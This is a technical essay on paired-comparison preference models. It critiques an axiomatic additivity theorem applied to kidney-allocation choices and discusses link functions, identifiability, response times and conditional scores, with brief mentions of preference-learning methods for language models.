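Interactions in the other direction can satisfy the axioms too. Let S measure a patient's total burden, and suppose people tend to favor the patient with the lower total, so that P(x over y) = S(y)/(S(x) + S(y)). Suppose one treatment lowers a total burden of 5 to 4, another lowers it to 3, and both together lower it to 2. The odds of favoring the treated patient over the untreated one are then 5/4 for the first treatment and 5/3 for the second. The odds for both together are 2.5, which is higher than the product of the separate odds, about 2.1.

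### Where the proof fails

Two routes lead from x to y‴, one through y′ and one through y″. With the worths 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the table, the odds are 2/3 × 3/5 along the first route and 2/4 × 4/5 along the second. Both products equal 2/5, as weak transitivity requires.

The proof regroups these four factors. Multiplying the two first steps gives 2/3 × 2/4 = 1/3, and multiplying the two second steps gives 3/5 × 4/5 = 12/25. The true odds, 2/5, are the geometric mean of these two products. The proof is correct up to this point. The next step is the claim that NC can hold only if the two products are equal, in which case both would equal the true odds and the log-odds would add. The reason given is "because of symmetry": if x and y‴ trade places, the same statement must hold.

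NC does hold when they trade places. Starting from y‴, the two single changes multiply the worth by 3/5 and 4/5, and both together multiply it by 3/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 2/5, by the same rule as before. But the first steps still give 1/3 and the second steps 12/25. Symmetry shows that the same kind of calculation works from both ends, but not that a change in one attribute has the same effect before and after a change in the other. The fourth part of the theorem, which covers context attributes, relies on the same inference.

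### A condition that does imply a sum

The proof needed the constant-effect condition, under which the probability of choosing one option over another that differs in only one attribute stays the same whatever values the two options share. In a score-difference model with a logistic link, this means that each change in an attribute has the same effect on the log-odds at every level of the other attributes.

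The condition is sufficient because we can turn a reference patient with no dependents, 10 years of life to gain and no time on the waiting list into any other patient by changing one attribute at a time. Each change adds an amount hᵢ(xᵢ) to the total score, and by the condition this amount depends only on the attribute that changes. The new patient's total score is therefore the reference patient's score plus the sum of the hᵢ(xᵢ), so the model is additive. The condition is also necessary, because shared values cancel in every additive model.

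With choice probabilities, unlike rankings, checking one attribute at a time is enough. The person in the earlier example scores patients by multiplying years of life by the chance of success and adding three points per dependent. This person always prefers more years, so their ranking of patients who differ only in years is consistent with a sum of scores. But going from 10 to 20 years adds 9 points when the chance of success is 0.9 and 5 when it is 0.5. With a strictly increasing link, the probability of choosing the 20-year patient over the 10-year patient therefore differs between the two cases, which violates the constant-effect condition.

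One could also repair NC by specifying the computation, requiring P(x over y‴) to equal T(P(x over y′), P(x over y″)) with the same T as in weak transitivity. The second change then has the same effect whether or not the first has taken place, which is the constant-effect condition again.

The condition can be tested directly by showing people pairs of patients who differ only in dependents, varying the years that both would gain, and checking whether the choice frequencies change. But small interactions are hard to detect this way. To distinguish the probabilities 2/5 and 4/9 from the example with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level, a researcher would need about 1,900 choices at each number of years. The participants whose choices Cousins and colleagues analyzed averaged fewer than 400 usable answers each.

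### How weak the axioms are

Cousins and colleagues describe their axioms as "strictly weaker" than those of classical choice theory. They note that weak transitivity does not assume that preferences are transitive overall or that they come from a single underlying utility. On its own, the axiom is very weak. Suppose there are only three patients, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.9. Complementarity holds, and so does weak transitivity if T(0.9, 0.9) = 0.1, T(0.1, 0.1) = 0.9, T(0.9, 0.1) = T(0.1, 0.9) = 0.5, and T(p, 0.5) = T(0.5, p) = p for each probability p. A continuous function can pass through these few points.

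Codomain span excludes the cycle, although Cousins and colleagues present it as a technical condition. Together, the first three axioms imply a single underlying score, which weak transitivity alone does not assume. Conversely, any score-difference model satisfies them if its total scores cover the whole number line and its link function is continuous and strictly increasing and covers every probability between 0 and 1. These axioms are therefore another way of stating a classical model.

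They correctly describe NC as weaker than additive utility, but this is hard to reconcile with the theorem. Every additive score-difference model satisfies NC, so if the theorem were true, NC would be equivalent to additivity for anyone who satisfied the first three axioms. In fact, NC is weaker than additivity even given those axioms, so adding it to them does not imply a sum of scores.

Codomain span also fails for the data the model is meant to explain. In the two kidney allocation studies that Cousins and colleagues use, the attributes allow 81 and 405 different patients. Comparisons with any one patient can produce at most that many probabilities, while the axiom requires every probability between 0 and 1. Even a countably infinite set would have too few options, so the first part of the theorem, which assumes a countable set, never applies to the same options as the later parts. The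 axiom can fail even if attributes vary continuously, because if there is a best possible patient, nobody beats that patient 60 percent of the time. If the 81 patients are treated as a sample from a much larger imaginary set, the axioms mostly concern choices that nobody has observed. For real data, the score-difference model therefore has to be assumed, because the theorem does not establish it.

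Choices made with certainty cause a different problem. Suppose a person always chooses A over B, B over C and A over C. Going from A to B by way of C combines the probabilities 1 and 0, and the result must be 1. Going from B to A by way of C also combines 1 and 0, but the result must be 0. No function T can give both results, so a person who always follows a consistent ranking of three options violates weak transitivity. Cousins and colleagues note this incompatibility in their proof, yet four of the five simulated decision-makers in their tests choose with certainty unless their rule produces a tie.

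For the same reason, the axiom cannot hold as printed, with T continuous for all probabilities from 0 to 1 inclusive. Under the logistic link, combining 0.999 with 0.001 gives 0.5, but combining 0.999 with 0.002 gives 0.67. Such differences persist however close the first number is to 1 and the second to 0, so T cannot be continuous at that point. The axiom makes sense only for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. A model with very large score differences can therefore approximate a person who always makes the same choice, but cannot match them exactly.

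There is also evidence against the axioms as a description of behavior. They imply weak stochastic transitivity, which means that if a person chooses x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time, they also choose x over z at least half the time. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of a lottery experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky and found that many individuals' choices violated this property. Cousins and colleagues cite Tversky's original experiment as a reason to move away from the classical axioms, but their own first three axioms also rule out such violations.

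They reply that the axioms describe an ideal, the process a person would prefer to follow without internal or external constraints. They call the first three axioms prescriptive and do not expect NC to hold for everyone. This is a reasonable defense of complementarity, and perhaps of weak transitivity, since many people would want to correct a cycle in their own choices once they noticed it. It does not apply to codomain span, which concerns the range of available options, not the quality of anyone's judgment.

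## What comparison data do and do not determine

Suppose the additive model is true for one person, and we could repeat every comparison often enough to learn the exact choice probabilities. How much we could then infer about the attribute scores would depend mainly on whether we also knew the link function.

### With a known link

If F is known and strictly increasing, we can invert it to get the difference between the total scores of x and y, which is F⁻¹(P(x over y)). When two kidney patients differ only in their number of dependents, the scores for all other attributes cancel, leaving the difference between their scores for dependents. For example, suppose the link is logistic and a patient with two dependents is chosen over one with none with probability 0.769. The log-odds are 1.2, so h(2) − h(0) = 1.2.

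The choices therefore determine every difference between two scores of the same attribute. As with rankings, each attribute's scores can still be shifted by their own constant, but knowing the link fixes the multiplier.

An attribute with k values thus has k − 1 meaningful numbers, and the analyst must choose the zero point. Fang and colleagues list two usual conventions for total scores, which also work for attribute scores: give one reference value a score of zero, or make the scores sum to zero. Under the second convention, scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 for zero, one and two dependents become −0.6, 0 and 0.6. The negative score does not mean that the person counts having no dependents against a patient. The zero point is still arbitrary if a neural network replaces the table of scores because, as *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (2026) notes, adding a constant to the whole function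 leaves every choice probability the same.

Some models add a separate score for each option to capture whatever its attributes miss. This creates a larger ambiguity, because one could raise the score for each year of life by 0.01 and lower each patient's own score by 0.01 per year without changing any patient's total. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which forces the separate scores to sum to zero and to be uncorrelated with the attributes. This convention assigns to the attributes everything that a linear function of them could explain, although the choices do not require it.

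### Scale, noise and importance

A known link has to include a known amount of noise. With a noise level σ, the logistic model is

P(x over y) = 1/(1 + e^(−d/σ))

where d is the difference in total scores. Suppose one person has weights of 2 and 1 on two attributes and a noise level of 1, while another has weights of 4 and 2 and a noise level of 2. One extra unit of the first attribute gives d/σ = 2 for both people, and a probability of 0.881. One extra unit of the second gives 1, and 0.731. The two people make the same choices in every comparison. Li and Xu state the general rule: multiplying all the weights and the noise level by the same positive number changes nothing, so analysts usually set σ to 1.

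This matters whenever someone compares fitted scores across people or occasions. If Ben's scores are all twice as large as Ann's, he may care twice as much about everything, or he may care just as much and choose more consistently. If a participant's scores all shrink by a third halfway through a survey, fatigue and a change of values explain it equally well. Only the ratios between a person's scores avoid this problem. Ann's and Ben's ratios are the same, so both would give up twelve years of life gained for one dependent.

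The UTA method rescales the scores so that totals run from 0 to 1, but this does not separate the two either. In the first example, both people then have weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and a noise level of 1/3. We can now estimate the noise, but only as a fraction of the difference in total score between the worst and best options.

Ratios between weights depend on units. At 0.6 per dependent and 0.05 per year of life gained, dependents look twelve times as important as years. If life gained is measured in decades, the weights are 0.6 and 0.5, which are nearly equal. Multiplying each weight by the attribute's range removes the units, but the result then depends on which options are on the list, as it did for Thierry's cars. If dependents range from 0 to 2 and life gained from 10 to 30 years, dependents account for 55 percent of the total. If life gained ranges from 1 to 40 years, their share falls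 to 38 percent. A statement such as "one dependent offsets twelve years" remains true under both changes, while "dependents matter most" does not.

### When the link is unknown

Nobody has direct evidence that a person's link is logistic. If we know only that the link is increasing and the same for all pairs, a higher choice probability means a larger score difference, and equal probabilities mean equal differences. This is less information than log-odds would provide under a logistic link, but more than a ranking, which gives only the sign of each difference.

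It can be enough. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proved a theorem about language models trained on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Suppose that two sets of scores, the true one and a rival, both reproduce the choice probabilities, each with its own increasing link. They must then put all the score differences in the same order, so each true difference equals m(rival difference) for some function m that never decreases. Now take three responses A, B and C. If A exceeds B by u on the rival scores, and B exceeds C by v, then A exceeds C by u + v. The true differences must add up in the same way, and therefore

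m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

This is Cauchy's functional equation. It implies that m(2u) = 2m(u), that m(u/2) = m(u)/2, and in general that m(qu) = qm(u) for every positive fraction q. Since m never decreases, the same rule holds for the numbers between fractions, so m(u) = au for some constant a. The rival scores are therefore the true scores in other units. The cube function fails because it leaves two steps of 1 unchanged but turns their total from 2 into 8.

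The theorem requires that, for any difference u within the range of the scores and any small difference v, some prompt has three responses whose scores are spaced by u and v, and that all three pairs can occur in the data. Data with only two responses per prompt cannot meet this condition. The link must also be the same for every prompt, which rules out noise that varies by prompt.

Comparison data can't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores, because people never compare responses to different prompts. Kallus's goal is to find the model with the highest average score within a fixed distance of a reference model. Neither these constants nor the unknown multiplier affects which model that is.

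### Sparse data and the ratio of two weights

Few studies of moral preferences offer such rich comparisons. Suppose a model has a logistic link and two attributes, weighted 3 and 1, that each patient either has or lacks. The four possible patients have total scores of 0, 1, 3 and 4. With weights of 4 and 1, their scores would be 0, 1, 4 and 5.

| Comparison | Difference, weights 3 and 1 | Difference, weights 4 and 1 | Choice probability |
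|---|---|---|---|
| Second attribute against neither | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| First attribute against second | 2 | 3 | 0.881 |
| First attribute against neither | 3 | 4 | 0.953 |
| Both attributes against neither | 4 | 5 | 0.982 |

The remaining two pairs repeat differences already in the table. Both columns increase from top to bottom, so an increasing link can fit the four probabilities exactly in either case. The logistic function does this for the first column, and a function that rises a little differently does it for the second. Some increasing link also fits for any other weights with a ratio above 2 to 1, including 100 to 1. Knowing all the probabilities exactly would therefore show only that the first attribute counts more than twice as much as the second. The 3 to 1 ratio comes from assuming that the link is logistic.

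Cauchy's equation does not help here because no patient lies halfway between two others. If the second attribute had a third value, worth another 1, the steps from the first value to the second and from the second to the third would both have a probability of 0.731, so the two steps would be equal. Both steps together would have a probability of 0.881, the same as the first attribute against one step of the second. The first attribute minus one step would therefore equal two steps, and the ratio would have to be 3 to 1 whatever the link.

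*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measures the other attributes against a continuous one. This attribute must vary continuously even when the others are held fixed, and widely enough to offset the other attributes and the noise combined. The other attributes may then take only a few values. An example from the paper, adapted here to kidney patients, shows why gaps in the continuous attribute's variation are harmful. Suppose the noise never exceeds 1 in either direction, having dependents is worth between 0 and 1, and the years of life in each pair differ by an amount worth between 2 and 5. The patient with more years is then always chosen, so the choices would be the same whether having dependents was worth 0.5 or 1. If some pairs had smaller differences in years, having dependents would sometimes determine the choice, and the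 data would help show how much it was worth.

### Learning scores and link together

Kallus developed three learning methods that do not assume a link. The first, PSPO, sorts the comparisons by score difference, finds the non-decreasing link that best fits the choices, and then adjusts the scores. The second, OSPO, estimates the link by smoothing the choices against the score differences, and is designed so that small errors in the link have only a second-order effect on the scores. Its estimation step does not distinguish a set of scores from the same scores with their signs reversed, so a final step checks that higher scores go with winning. The third, RSPO, uses no link. It compares pairs with pairs to find scores whose differences are larger in comparisons the first response won than in comparisons it lost. This target is hard to optimize, so in practice Kallus replaced it with a smooth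 one based on the logistic function.

The benchmark was direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons and assumes a logistic link. Kallus simulated choices from a mixture of two logistic curves, one shifted left and the other right by the same amount. With no shift, a score difference of 0.5 gives a choice probability of 0.88. With the largest shift, 1.5, the same difference hardly affects the choice, giving a probability of 0.51, while a difference of 2.5 still almost always decides it, with a probability of 0.99.

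In 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 comparisons each, all the methods did well with no shift. DPO got worse as the shift grew, as did RSPO because of its logistic substitute. OSPO did best throughout, and PSPO stayed nearly level. A second experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on simulated choices between responses to 5,000 prompts. The simulated judge used scores from a larger model. DPO again got worse as the link moved away from the logistic, but this time OSPO and PSPO were unstable, and RSPO was the steadiest of the new methods. Kallus treats this result as qualitative because the experiment had only four repetitions. Both experiments show that assuming the wrong link can hurt performance, but the mismatch was built into the simulations, so they do not measure how far real people's links are from the logistic.

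*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) applies the same idea as PSPO to sports results and other comparisons. The method starts with a logistic fit, then alternates between updating the link and the scores. To update the link, it sorts the pairs by score difference and averages neighbors whenever the win rate falls where it should rise. If differences of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 have win rates of 0.60, 0.72 and 0.66, the last two both become 0.69. The fit to the training data never gets worse from one round to the next, and Yamasaki found that the method could improve predictions and rankings for football, baseball and tennis. But the search for scores may stop at a solution that isn't the best. The fitted link can also have flat stretches, where two players with different scores come out exactly tied, so Yamasaki ranks players by their summed win probabilities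 instead of their scores.

A flexible link does not make up for sparse data. For the four patients above, every ratio over 2 to 1 fits perfectly, so an alternating method would return the first such ratio it reached.

All these methods also assume that one link applies to every pair. If the noise can change from pair to pair, and we know only that the better option wins more than half the time, the choices determine little beyond which option is better in each pair. Kallus points out that the scores can then change in any way that leaves every winner the same, unless they have a very simple form such as a weighted sum of measured features. Even in that form, the error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for methods that can rely on a common link.

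*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) shows that an AI system can still improve without recovering any scores. The algorithm makes a small random change to the system, asks a judge to compare batches of behavior from the old and new versions, and takes a majority vote. It then moves the system in the direction of the change if the new version won and in the opposite direction if it lost. The paper proves that this process converges to a point where small changes bring no further improvement, up to a limit set by how well the judge can distinguish similar versions. The algorithm needs fresh comparisons at every step, and it does not estimate how much one attribute is worth in terms of another.

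### False interactions

A wrong link can also make an additive person look as if attributes interacted. Suppose the true link is probit, and each of two improvements raises a patient's total score by 1. The probabilities of choosing the improved patient over the original are then 0.841 for either improvement and 0.977 for both. An analyst who assumes a logistic link converts them to log-odds:

| Improvement | Probit score difference | Choice probability | Log-odds |
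|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | 0.841 | 1.67 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.841 | 1.67 |
| Both | 2 | 0.977 | 3.76 |

The separate effects add up to 3.34, so the analyst would report that the two improvements reinforce each other by 0.42, even though they do not interact. The opposite mistake is also possible. If the link were logistic and each improvement had log-odds of 1.67, both together would win with probability 0.966, and a probit analysis would give a total effect of 1.82 instead of 2, the sum of the separate effects.

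This error would usually go undetected in small samples. A researcher would need about 2,600 choices for each of the three comparisons to detect the 0.42 with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. Large surveys collect that many, but they pool people with different scores, and pooling can itself distort the apparent link.

Testing the constant-effect condition avoids this mistake because the test does not depend on the link. A person with additive preferences favors the patient with the first improvement 84.1 percent of the time, whether both patients have the second improvement or neither does. But a mismatch between single and double improvements may occur only because the assumed link is wrong.

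### Testing the link with chains

We can test the link with a chain of comparisons along one attribute. Three patients have zero, one and two dependents and are otherwise identical, so interactions between attributes cannot affect the result. If a person chooses the patient with one dependent over the patient with none, and the patient with two over the patient with one, each with probability 0.841, a logistic link predicts a probability of 0.966 for choosing the patient with two over the patient with none, and a probit link predicts 0.977. The two probabilities don't have to be equal, and the scores for dependents can have any shape, because the test requires only that the score difference from zero to one dependent and the difference from one to two add up to the difference from zero to two.

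Short steps are nearly useless for telling the logistic and probit links apart. If each of two steps has a probability of 0.6, the logistic link predicts 0.692 for the two combined and the probit link predicts 0.694. The predictions differ noticeably only when one option wins almost every time, and in that range each additional choice provides little information.

Some results would rule out every increasing link. Fang and colleagues describe strong stochastic transitivity: if x beats y and y beats z, each at least half the time, then x must beat z at least as often as the more lopsided of those two comparisons. Suppose two dependents beat one, and one beats none, 84.1 percent of the time, but two beat none only 80 percent of the time. With an increasing link, the score gap between two dependents and none would have to be smaller than either of the two positive gaps that add up to it. This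 is impossible, so the score-difference model fails for these patients whichever increasing link is chosen.

*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) turns this idea into a formal test for a whole dataset. The test fits a separate total score for each option under a chosen link, then measures how far the observed choice frequencies are from the fitted probabilities. Because the total scores are unrestricted, interactions between attributes cannot cause a rejection. A rejection means that either the link is wrong or no total score fits. When every pair has been compared equally often, the smallest detectable average deviation is proportional to 1/√(nk), where n is the number of options and k is the number of comparisons per pair. Detecting a deviation half as large therefore takes four times as many comparisons. Passing the test does not establish that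 the link is correct, and the test does not check pairs that nobody compared.

### Which pairs to compare

Even with the right link, the choice of pairs can leave scores undetermined. If the two patients in each pair are always the same age, the score for age cancels out, so it can't be learned from any number of answers.

Correlated attributes can also prevent comparisons from determining the scores. Suppose that in every pair, the patient with one more dependent has ten fewer years to gain. With scores of 0.6 per dependent and 0.05 per year, the difference is always 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 in favor of the patient with more dependents. Scores of 1.1 and 0.1 give the same difference, and so do −0.4 and −0.05, which would mean that the person favors patients with fewer dependents and fewer years to gain. If the correlation is strong but imperfect, the data determine the scores in principle, but the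 estimates are imprecise. At a correlation of −0.9, a researcher needs roughly five times as many comparisons for the same precision as with uncorrelated attributes.

Li and Xu give the general condition for identifying the weights of a linear model with a known link function. Each compared pair gives one equation, whose coefficients are the differences between the two options' attributes. The choices determine the weights if and only if there are as many independent equations as unknown weights. The same condition covers scores that are nonlinear in an attribute, since a separate weight can represent each step from one value of the attribute to the next.

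Under this condition, comparisons can determine the weights even when they don't link all the options. That is impossible when each option has its own separate score, because nothing relates the scores of two groups if no option in one is compared with an option in the other. In an example from Li and Xu, people compare a patient who has both attributes with one who has neither, and a patient who has only the first with one who has only the second. No chain of comparisons connects the two pairs, but the first pair gives the sum of the two weights and the second gives their difference. If the sum is 4 and the difference is 2, the weights must be 3 and 1.

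The connection depends entirely on the assumption of additivity. Suppose the true weights are 3 and 1, but having both attributes is worth 1 more than the sum of their weights. The analyst then observes a sum of 5 instead of 4 and infers weights of 3.5 and 1.5. Two equations with two unknowns can be fitted perfectly, so the error can't be detected from these data. Only additional pairs that are redundant under the additive model can show that it is false.

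Even a well-chosen set of pairs can produce answers that give no finite estimate. If a person picks the patient with more dependents in all 40 comparisons that test this attribute, raising its score always improves the fit, so the best estimate is infinite. Statisticians call this separation. The answers are hard to reconcile with a probability below about 0.93 of picking that patient, which puts the log-odds above roughly 2.5, but they set no upper limit. Analysts usually add a penalty for large scores to get a finite estimate, but Li and Xu warn that the strength of the penalty then largely determines its size. People who follow a strict rule are the most likely to cause separation, so their scores can be the least certain even though they answer consistently.

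### What response times add

A single choice shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. Response time may help, since people tend to answer faster when one option is clearly better. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times only to rank comparisons. Because some people are generally faster than others, it ranks comparisons within a group, such as one person's answers. It then fits scores so that the chosen option scores higher than the rejected one, with a gap that tends to be larger for faster answers. When a group has only one comparison, the method reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

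In tests with simulated choices and response times, the method matched the Bradley-Terry model while using 61 to 83 percent as much data. Shuffling the times removed this advantage, so it came from the times and not from the new fitting procedure. But the simulations assumed that larger score differences produce faster answers. That assumption needs checking in people, because a difficult description or a lapse of attention also slows an answer.

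Response times can give the order of score differences, which is also what choice probabilities give when the link is unknown. They do so without asking each question many times, and they can still separate strong preferences from weak ones when a person always answers a question the same way. But they have the same limits as choice probabilities. For the four patients with two attributes, a perfect ordering of the differences by speed would again show only that the ratio of the weights exceeds 2 to 1. Because the method does not compare times across people, it also cannot show whether Ben cares more than Ann or is just more consistent.

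Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, go further by specifying how response time depends on the scores. They asked 30 people to choose between mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each attribute. They use an additive model and assume that average response time falls exponentially as the score difference grows, and that looking longer at an attribute suggests it is important. They report that models using choices, response times and looking times together matched the participants' preferences better.

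The extra precision depends on those assumptions. People may look longer at a price because it matters to them or because the tariff is hard to read. The model also restricts total scores to between 0 and 1 and has no separate noise level in its logistic link, so the best possible contract beats the worst with a probability of at most 0.73. The model therefore cannot fit a participant who always rejects the worst contract, however well response times track the order of the differences.

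## Interactions between attributes and conditional scores

Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, argued that ethicists often assume additivity without noticing when they draw a general conclusion from a pair of contrasting cases. In the best-known argument of this kind, James Rachels (1975) described two men who each plan to drown a young cousin. Smith carries out his plan, while Jones finds his cousin already unconscious under water and lets him die. Smith seems no worse than Jones, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

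According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2002), Kagan replied that this conclusion follows only if a factor that matters at all makes a difference in every such pair. This would be true if an act's moral status were "the net balance or sum" of the separate effects of its factors. But one could describe another equally well-matched pair of cases in which the killing seems far worse. If both pairs were good evidence, killing would in itself be both worse and no worse than letting die. Kagan also questioned why the factors should combine by addition instead of multiplication or some other function.

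The objection applies to every additive model described so far, including those with threshold scores or diminishing returns. In these models, if a person is equally likely to choose either of two patients who differ only in their number of dependents, the two numbers have the same score, so swapping one for the other cannot affect any other choice. The objection does not apply to score-difference models in general, because they can give each patient any total score. The question about multiplication is less serious, because logarithms turn a product of positive factors into a sum. But zero has no logarithm, so taking logarithms does not help when one attribute makes another irrelevant.

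Kagan's claim is about what makes acts right or wrong. *The Structure of Normative Ethics* (Kagan, 1992) distinguishes this from what people appeal to when they decide. A person could judge additively even if morality is not additive, or judge non-additively even if it is, so the argument is a reason to look for interactions in people's choices but not evidence that they exist.

In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) replies that contrast arguments rely on a naive version of additivity. On a view inspired by Kant, happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. Adding one value for virtue to one value for happiness cannot give this result. Brown instead adds the value of "virtuous" to the value of a non-overlapping part, "not virtuous, or happy". For a vicious person, happiness enters through a different part, "virtuous, or happy", so its effect can have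 the opposite sign. With parts like these, additivity places almost no constraint on the values of whole situations. Assuming that scores add up therefore restricts a person's choices only after we have fixed what gets a score.

Schwarz also defends an additive view of value in *Is value additive?*, but adds up the values of things an agent desires for their own sake, which need not be the attributes a survey lists. For example, someone might care about children growing up with a parent, which depends on the combination of a patient's dependents and years of life.

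### Scores that depend on an option's own context

Cousins and colleagues allow for interactions with their fifth axiom, conditionally interactive compositionality. It designates one or more attributes as context attributes and applies NC only to changes in the others. (The axiom as printed has y″, the option with one change, where it needs y‴, the option with both. It would then require a probability to determine itself, which is true of every model.)

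The fourth part of Theorem 3.4 states that this axiom and the first three imply

P(x over y) = F( [h₁(x₁ | c(x)) + … + hₙ(xₙ | c(x))] − [h₁(y₁ | c(y)) + … + hₙ(yₙ | c(y))] )

where c(x) stands for the values of x's context attributes, and h₁(x₁ | c(x)) is the conditional score of x's first attribute in that context. A context attribute has a score too, which can depend only on the other context attributes.

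The model scores each option using that option's own value of the context attribute. Suppose the context attribute is the number of dependents, and a person compares a patient with two dependents to a patient with none. The model scores the first patient's years of life with the table for two dependents and the second patient's with the table for none. Neither patient's attributes affect the other's total, so the model is still a score-difference model and rules out cycles, just as an additive model does.

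Cousins and colleagues prove the conditional and unconditional theorems together, so both proofs have the same gap. The same model, in which each attribute adds to an option's worth, is a counterexample to both theorems. It satisfies the conditional axiom for any choice of context attributes, but if at least two attributes remain outside the context, they still interact.

A restricted version of the constant-effect condition repairs the theorem. When two options have the same context and differ in only one other attribute, the choice probability must not depend on the non-context values they share, although it may change with the context. Applying the earlier derivation separately within each context then gives

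total score = b(context) + one conditional score for each non-context attribute

where b is the total score of a reference patient in each context and can be any number. If dependents are the context and two patients differ only in years of life gained, changing how much both drink must leave the choice frequencies the same, while changing how many dependents both have may alter them.

Theorem 3.6 restates the model as a decision tree that sorts patients by their context attributes, with a separate additive model of the remaining attributes at the end of each branch. If the context is the number of dependents, which can be 0, 1 or 2, the tree has three branches. The context attributes have no scores of their own, because the scores at the end of each branch can include b(context).

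### Two descriptions of the same choices

The following total scores give a simple example of an interaction.

| | Low life gain | High life gain |
|---|---|---|
| No dependents | 0 | 1 |
| One dependent | 1.5 | 1.5 |

No sum of one score for dependents and one for life gain fits this table, because high gain scores 1 more than low gain in the top row but the same in the bottom row. Changing the link does not help, because under any link an additive model gives the same probability of choosing the high-gain patient whether neither patient has dependents or both do. With a logistic link, the scores in the table give 73 percent when neither has dependents and 50 percent when both do.

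One way to describe this person is that life gain matters to them only in patients without dependents, so dependents are the context attribute. Having a dependent scores 1.5. High gain scores 1 for patients without dependents and 0 for patients with a dependent.

Another description is that dependents matter less when the life gain is large, which makes life gain the context attribute. A high gain always scores 1, and a dependent scores 1.5 when the gain is low and 0.5 when it is high. A patient with one dependent and a high gain has a total of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, as before.

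The two descriptions give the same total for each of the four patients, so they predict the same probability for every pair under every link. The choices therefore do not identify the context attribute, but they do identify the size of the interaction if the link is known. High gain adds 1 without dependents and 0 with one, a change of −1. A dependent adds 1.5 at low gain and 0.5 at high gain, also a change of −1. These changes are always equal because both are the same combination of the four totals, 1.5 − 1.5 − 1 + 0.

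The descriptions can lead to different predictions when extended to new values. Suppose a very high gain gives a patient without dependents a total of 2. If life gain never matters in patients with dependents, a patient with one dependent and a very high gain still scores 1.5, and people would favor the patient without dependents 62 percent of the time. If dependents instead matter less as the gain grows, a dependent might add nothing at this level, and the two patients would tie. Only choices involving the new value can show which extension is right.

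More attributes can help identify which attribute is the context, but only if there are more interactions. If dependents interact with both life gain and drinking, only dependents can be the sole context. If the only interaction is between dependents and life gain, either could be the context, regardless of how many attributes the patients have or how many choices the person makes. Cousins and colleagues describe one participant, P4, as counting life gain only for patients without dependents. If P4 has no other interaction, the same choices also fit a description in which life gain determines how dependents count.

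Some rules have no natural context attribute. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, describe an evaluator who grades students in mathematics, physics and languages and cares most about science. If a student is weak in one science, the evaluator gives more weight to the other, and otherwise to languages. When two students both have 40 points in mathematics, the evaluator prefers the one with 90 in physics and 60 in languages to the one with 60 in physics and 90 in languages. When both have 80 points in mathematics, the preference reverses. Either mathematics or physics can serve as the context in a model that fits these preferences, but the rule treats the two sciences alike, so calling either one "the context" misdescribes it.

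### Constants that move between scores

Even when we know the context attribute, the choices do not fully determine the conditional scores. To show this, we add a third attribute, drinking, to the example and assume that not drinking is worth 0.8 more than heavy drinking in every patient. The context attribute is the number of dependents. For patients without dependents, high gain scores 1, not drinking scores 0.8, and everything else scores 0. The table shows three sets of scores for patients with one dependent.

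| Scores for patients with one dependent | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dependent itself | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Low life gain | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| High life gain | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Heavy drinking | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| No drinking | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

A patient with one dependent, a low gain and no drinking has a total of 2.3 in every version, and the other totals also match across versions. The constant of 1.5 can be assigned to any of the three attributes or divided among them.

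This constant applies only to patients with a dependent, so unlike the constants in an ordinary additive model, it does not cancel when the other patient has no dependent. It can change only because another score for the same patients changes by the opposite amount.

In Version C, not drinking raises a patient's score by 0.8 whether or not the patient has a dependent. A plot of the scores would be misleading, because not drinking scores 2.3 in patients with a dependent and 0.8 in those without, which makes it look almost three times as important in patients with a dependent.

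With a known link, the choices determine the difference between any two values of a non-context attribute within a context, and the effect of a change of context on a fully described patient's score. They do not determine a dependent's own score, which varies with the choice of zero point. That score is 1.5 if every attribute's score is zero at low gain, 0.5 if the zero is at high gain, and 1.0 if each context's scores average zero. Changing the zero point can therefore change how important the context attribute appears in a conditional model, whereas in an additive model it never changes the difference between two scores.

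Cousins and colleagues in effect adopt the averaging convention. When they fit the model, they add a small penalty for squared differences between an attribute's scores in different contexts. Because the choices leave the constants open, this penalty decides them, however small it is. It makes each attribute's scores have the same average in every context and assigns what remains to the context attribute's own score, which carries no penalty. (They also require each score to only rise or only fall with its attribute, which can sometimes prevent this.)

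The penalty does not help choose the context. In the example with four patients, its minimum is 0.5 whichever attribute is the context. The two minimums are also equal for any other single interaction between two attributes with the same number of levels. Cousins and colleagues choose the context by fitting a model for each candidate and keeping the one that best predicts held-out answers. If two candidates describe the true interaction equally well, this choice depends on chance patterns involving the remaining attributes.

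### How much flexibility a context adds

In the first of the two kidney studies that Cousins and colleagues analyze, patients have four attributes (dependents, decades of life gained, drinks per day and crimes), each with three values. An additive model needs two numbers for each attribute, or eight in total. A conditional model needs two numbers for each non-context attribute in every context, plus the reference patients' totals, one of which is zero.

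| Context attributes | Contexts | Numbers for reference patients | Numbers for other attributes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 × 8 | 8 |
| One | 3 | 2 | 3 × 6 | 20 |
| Two | 9 | 8 | 9 × 4 | 44 |
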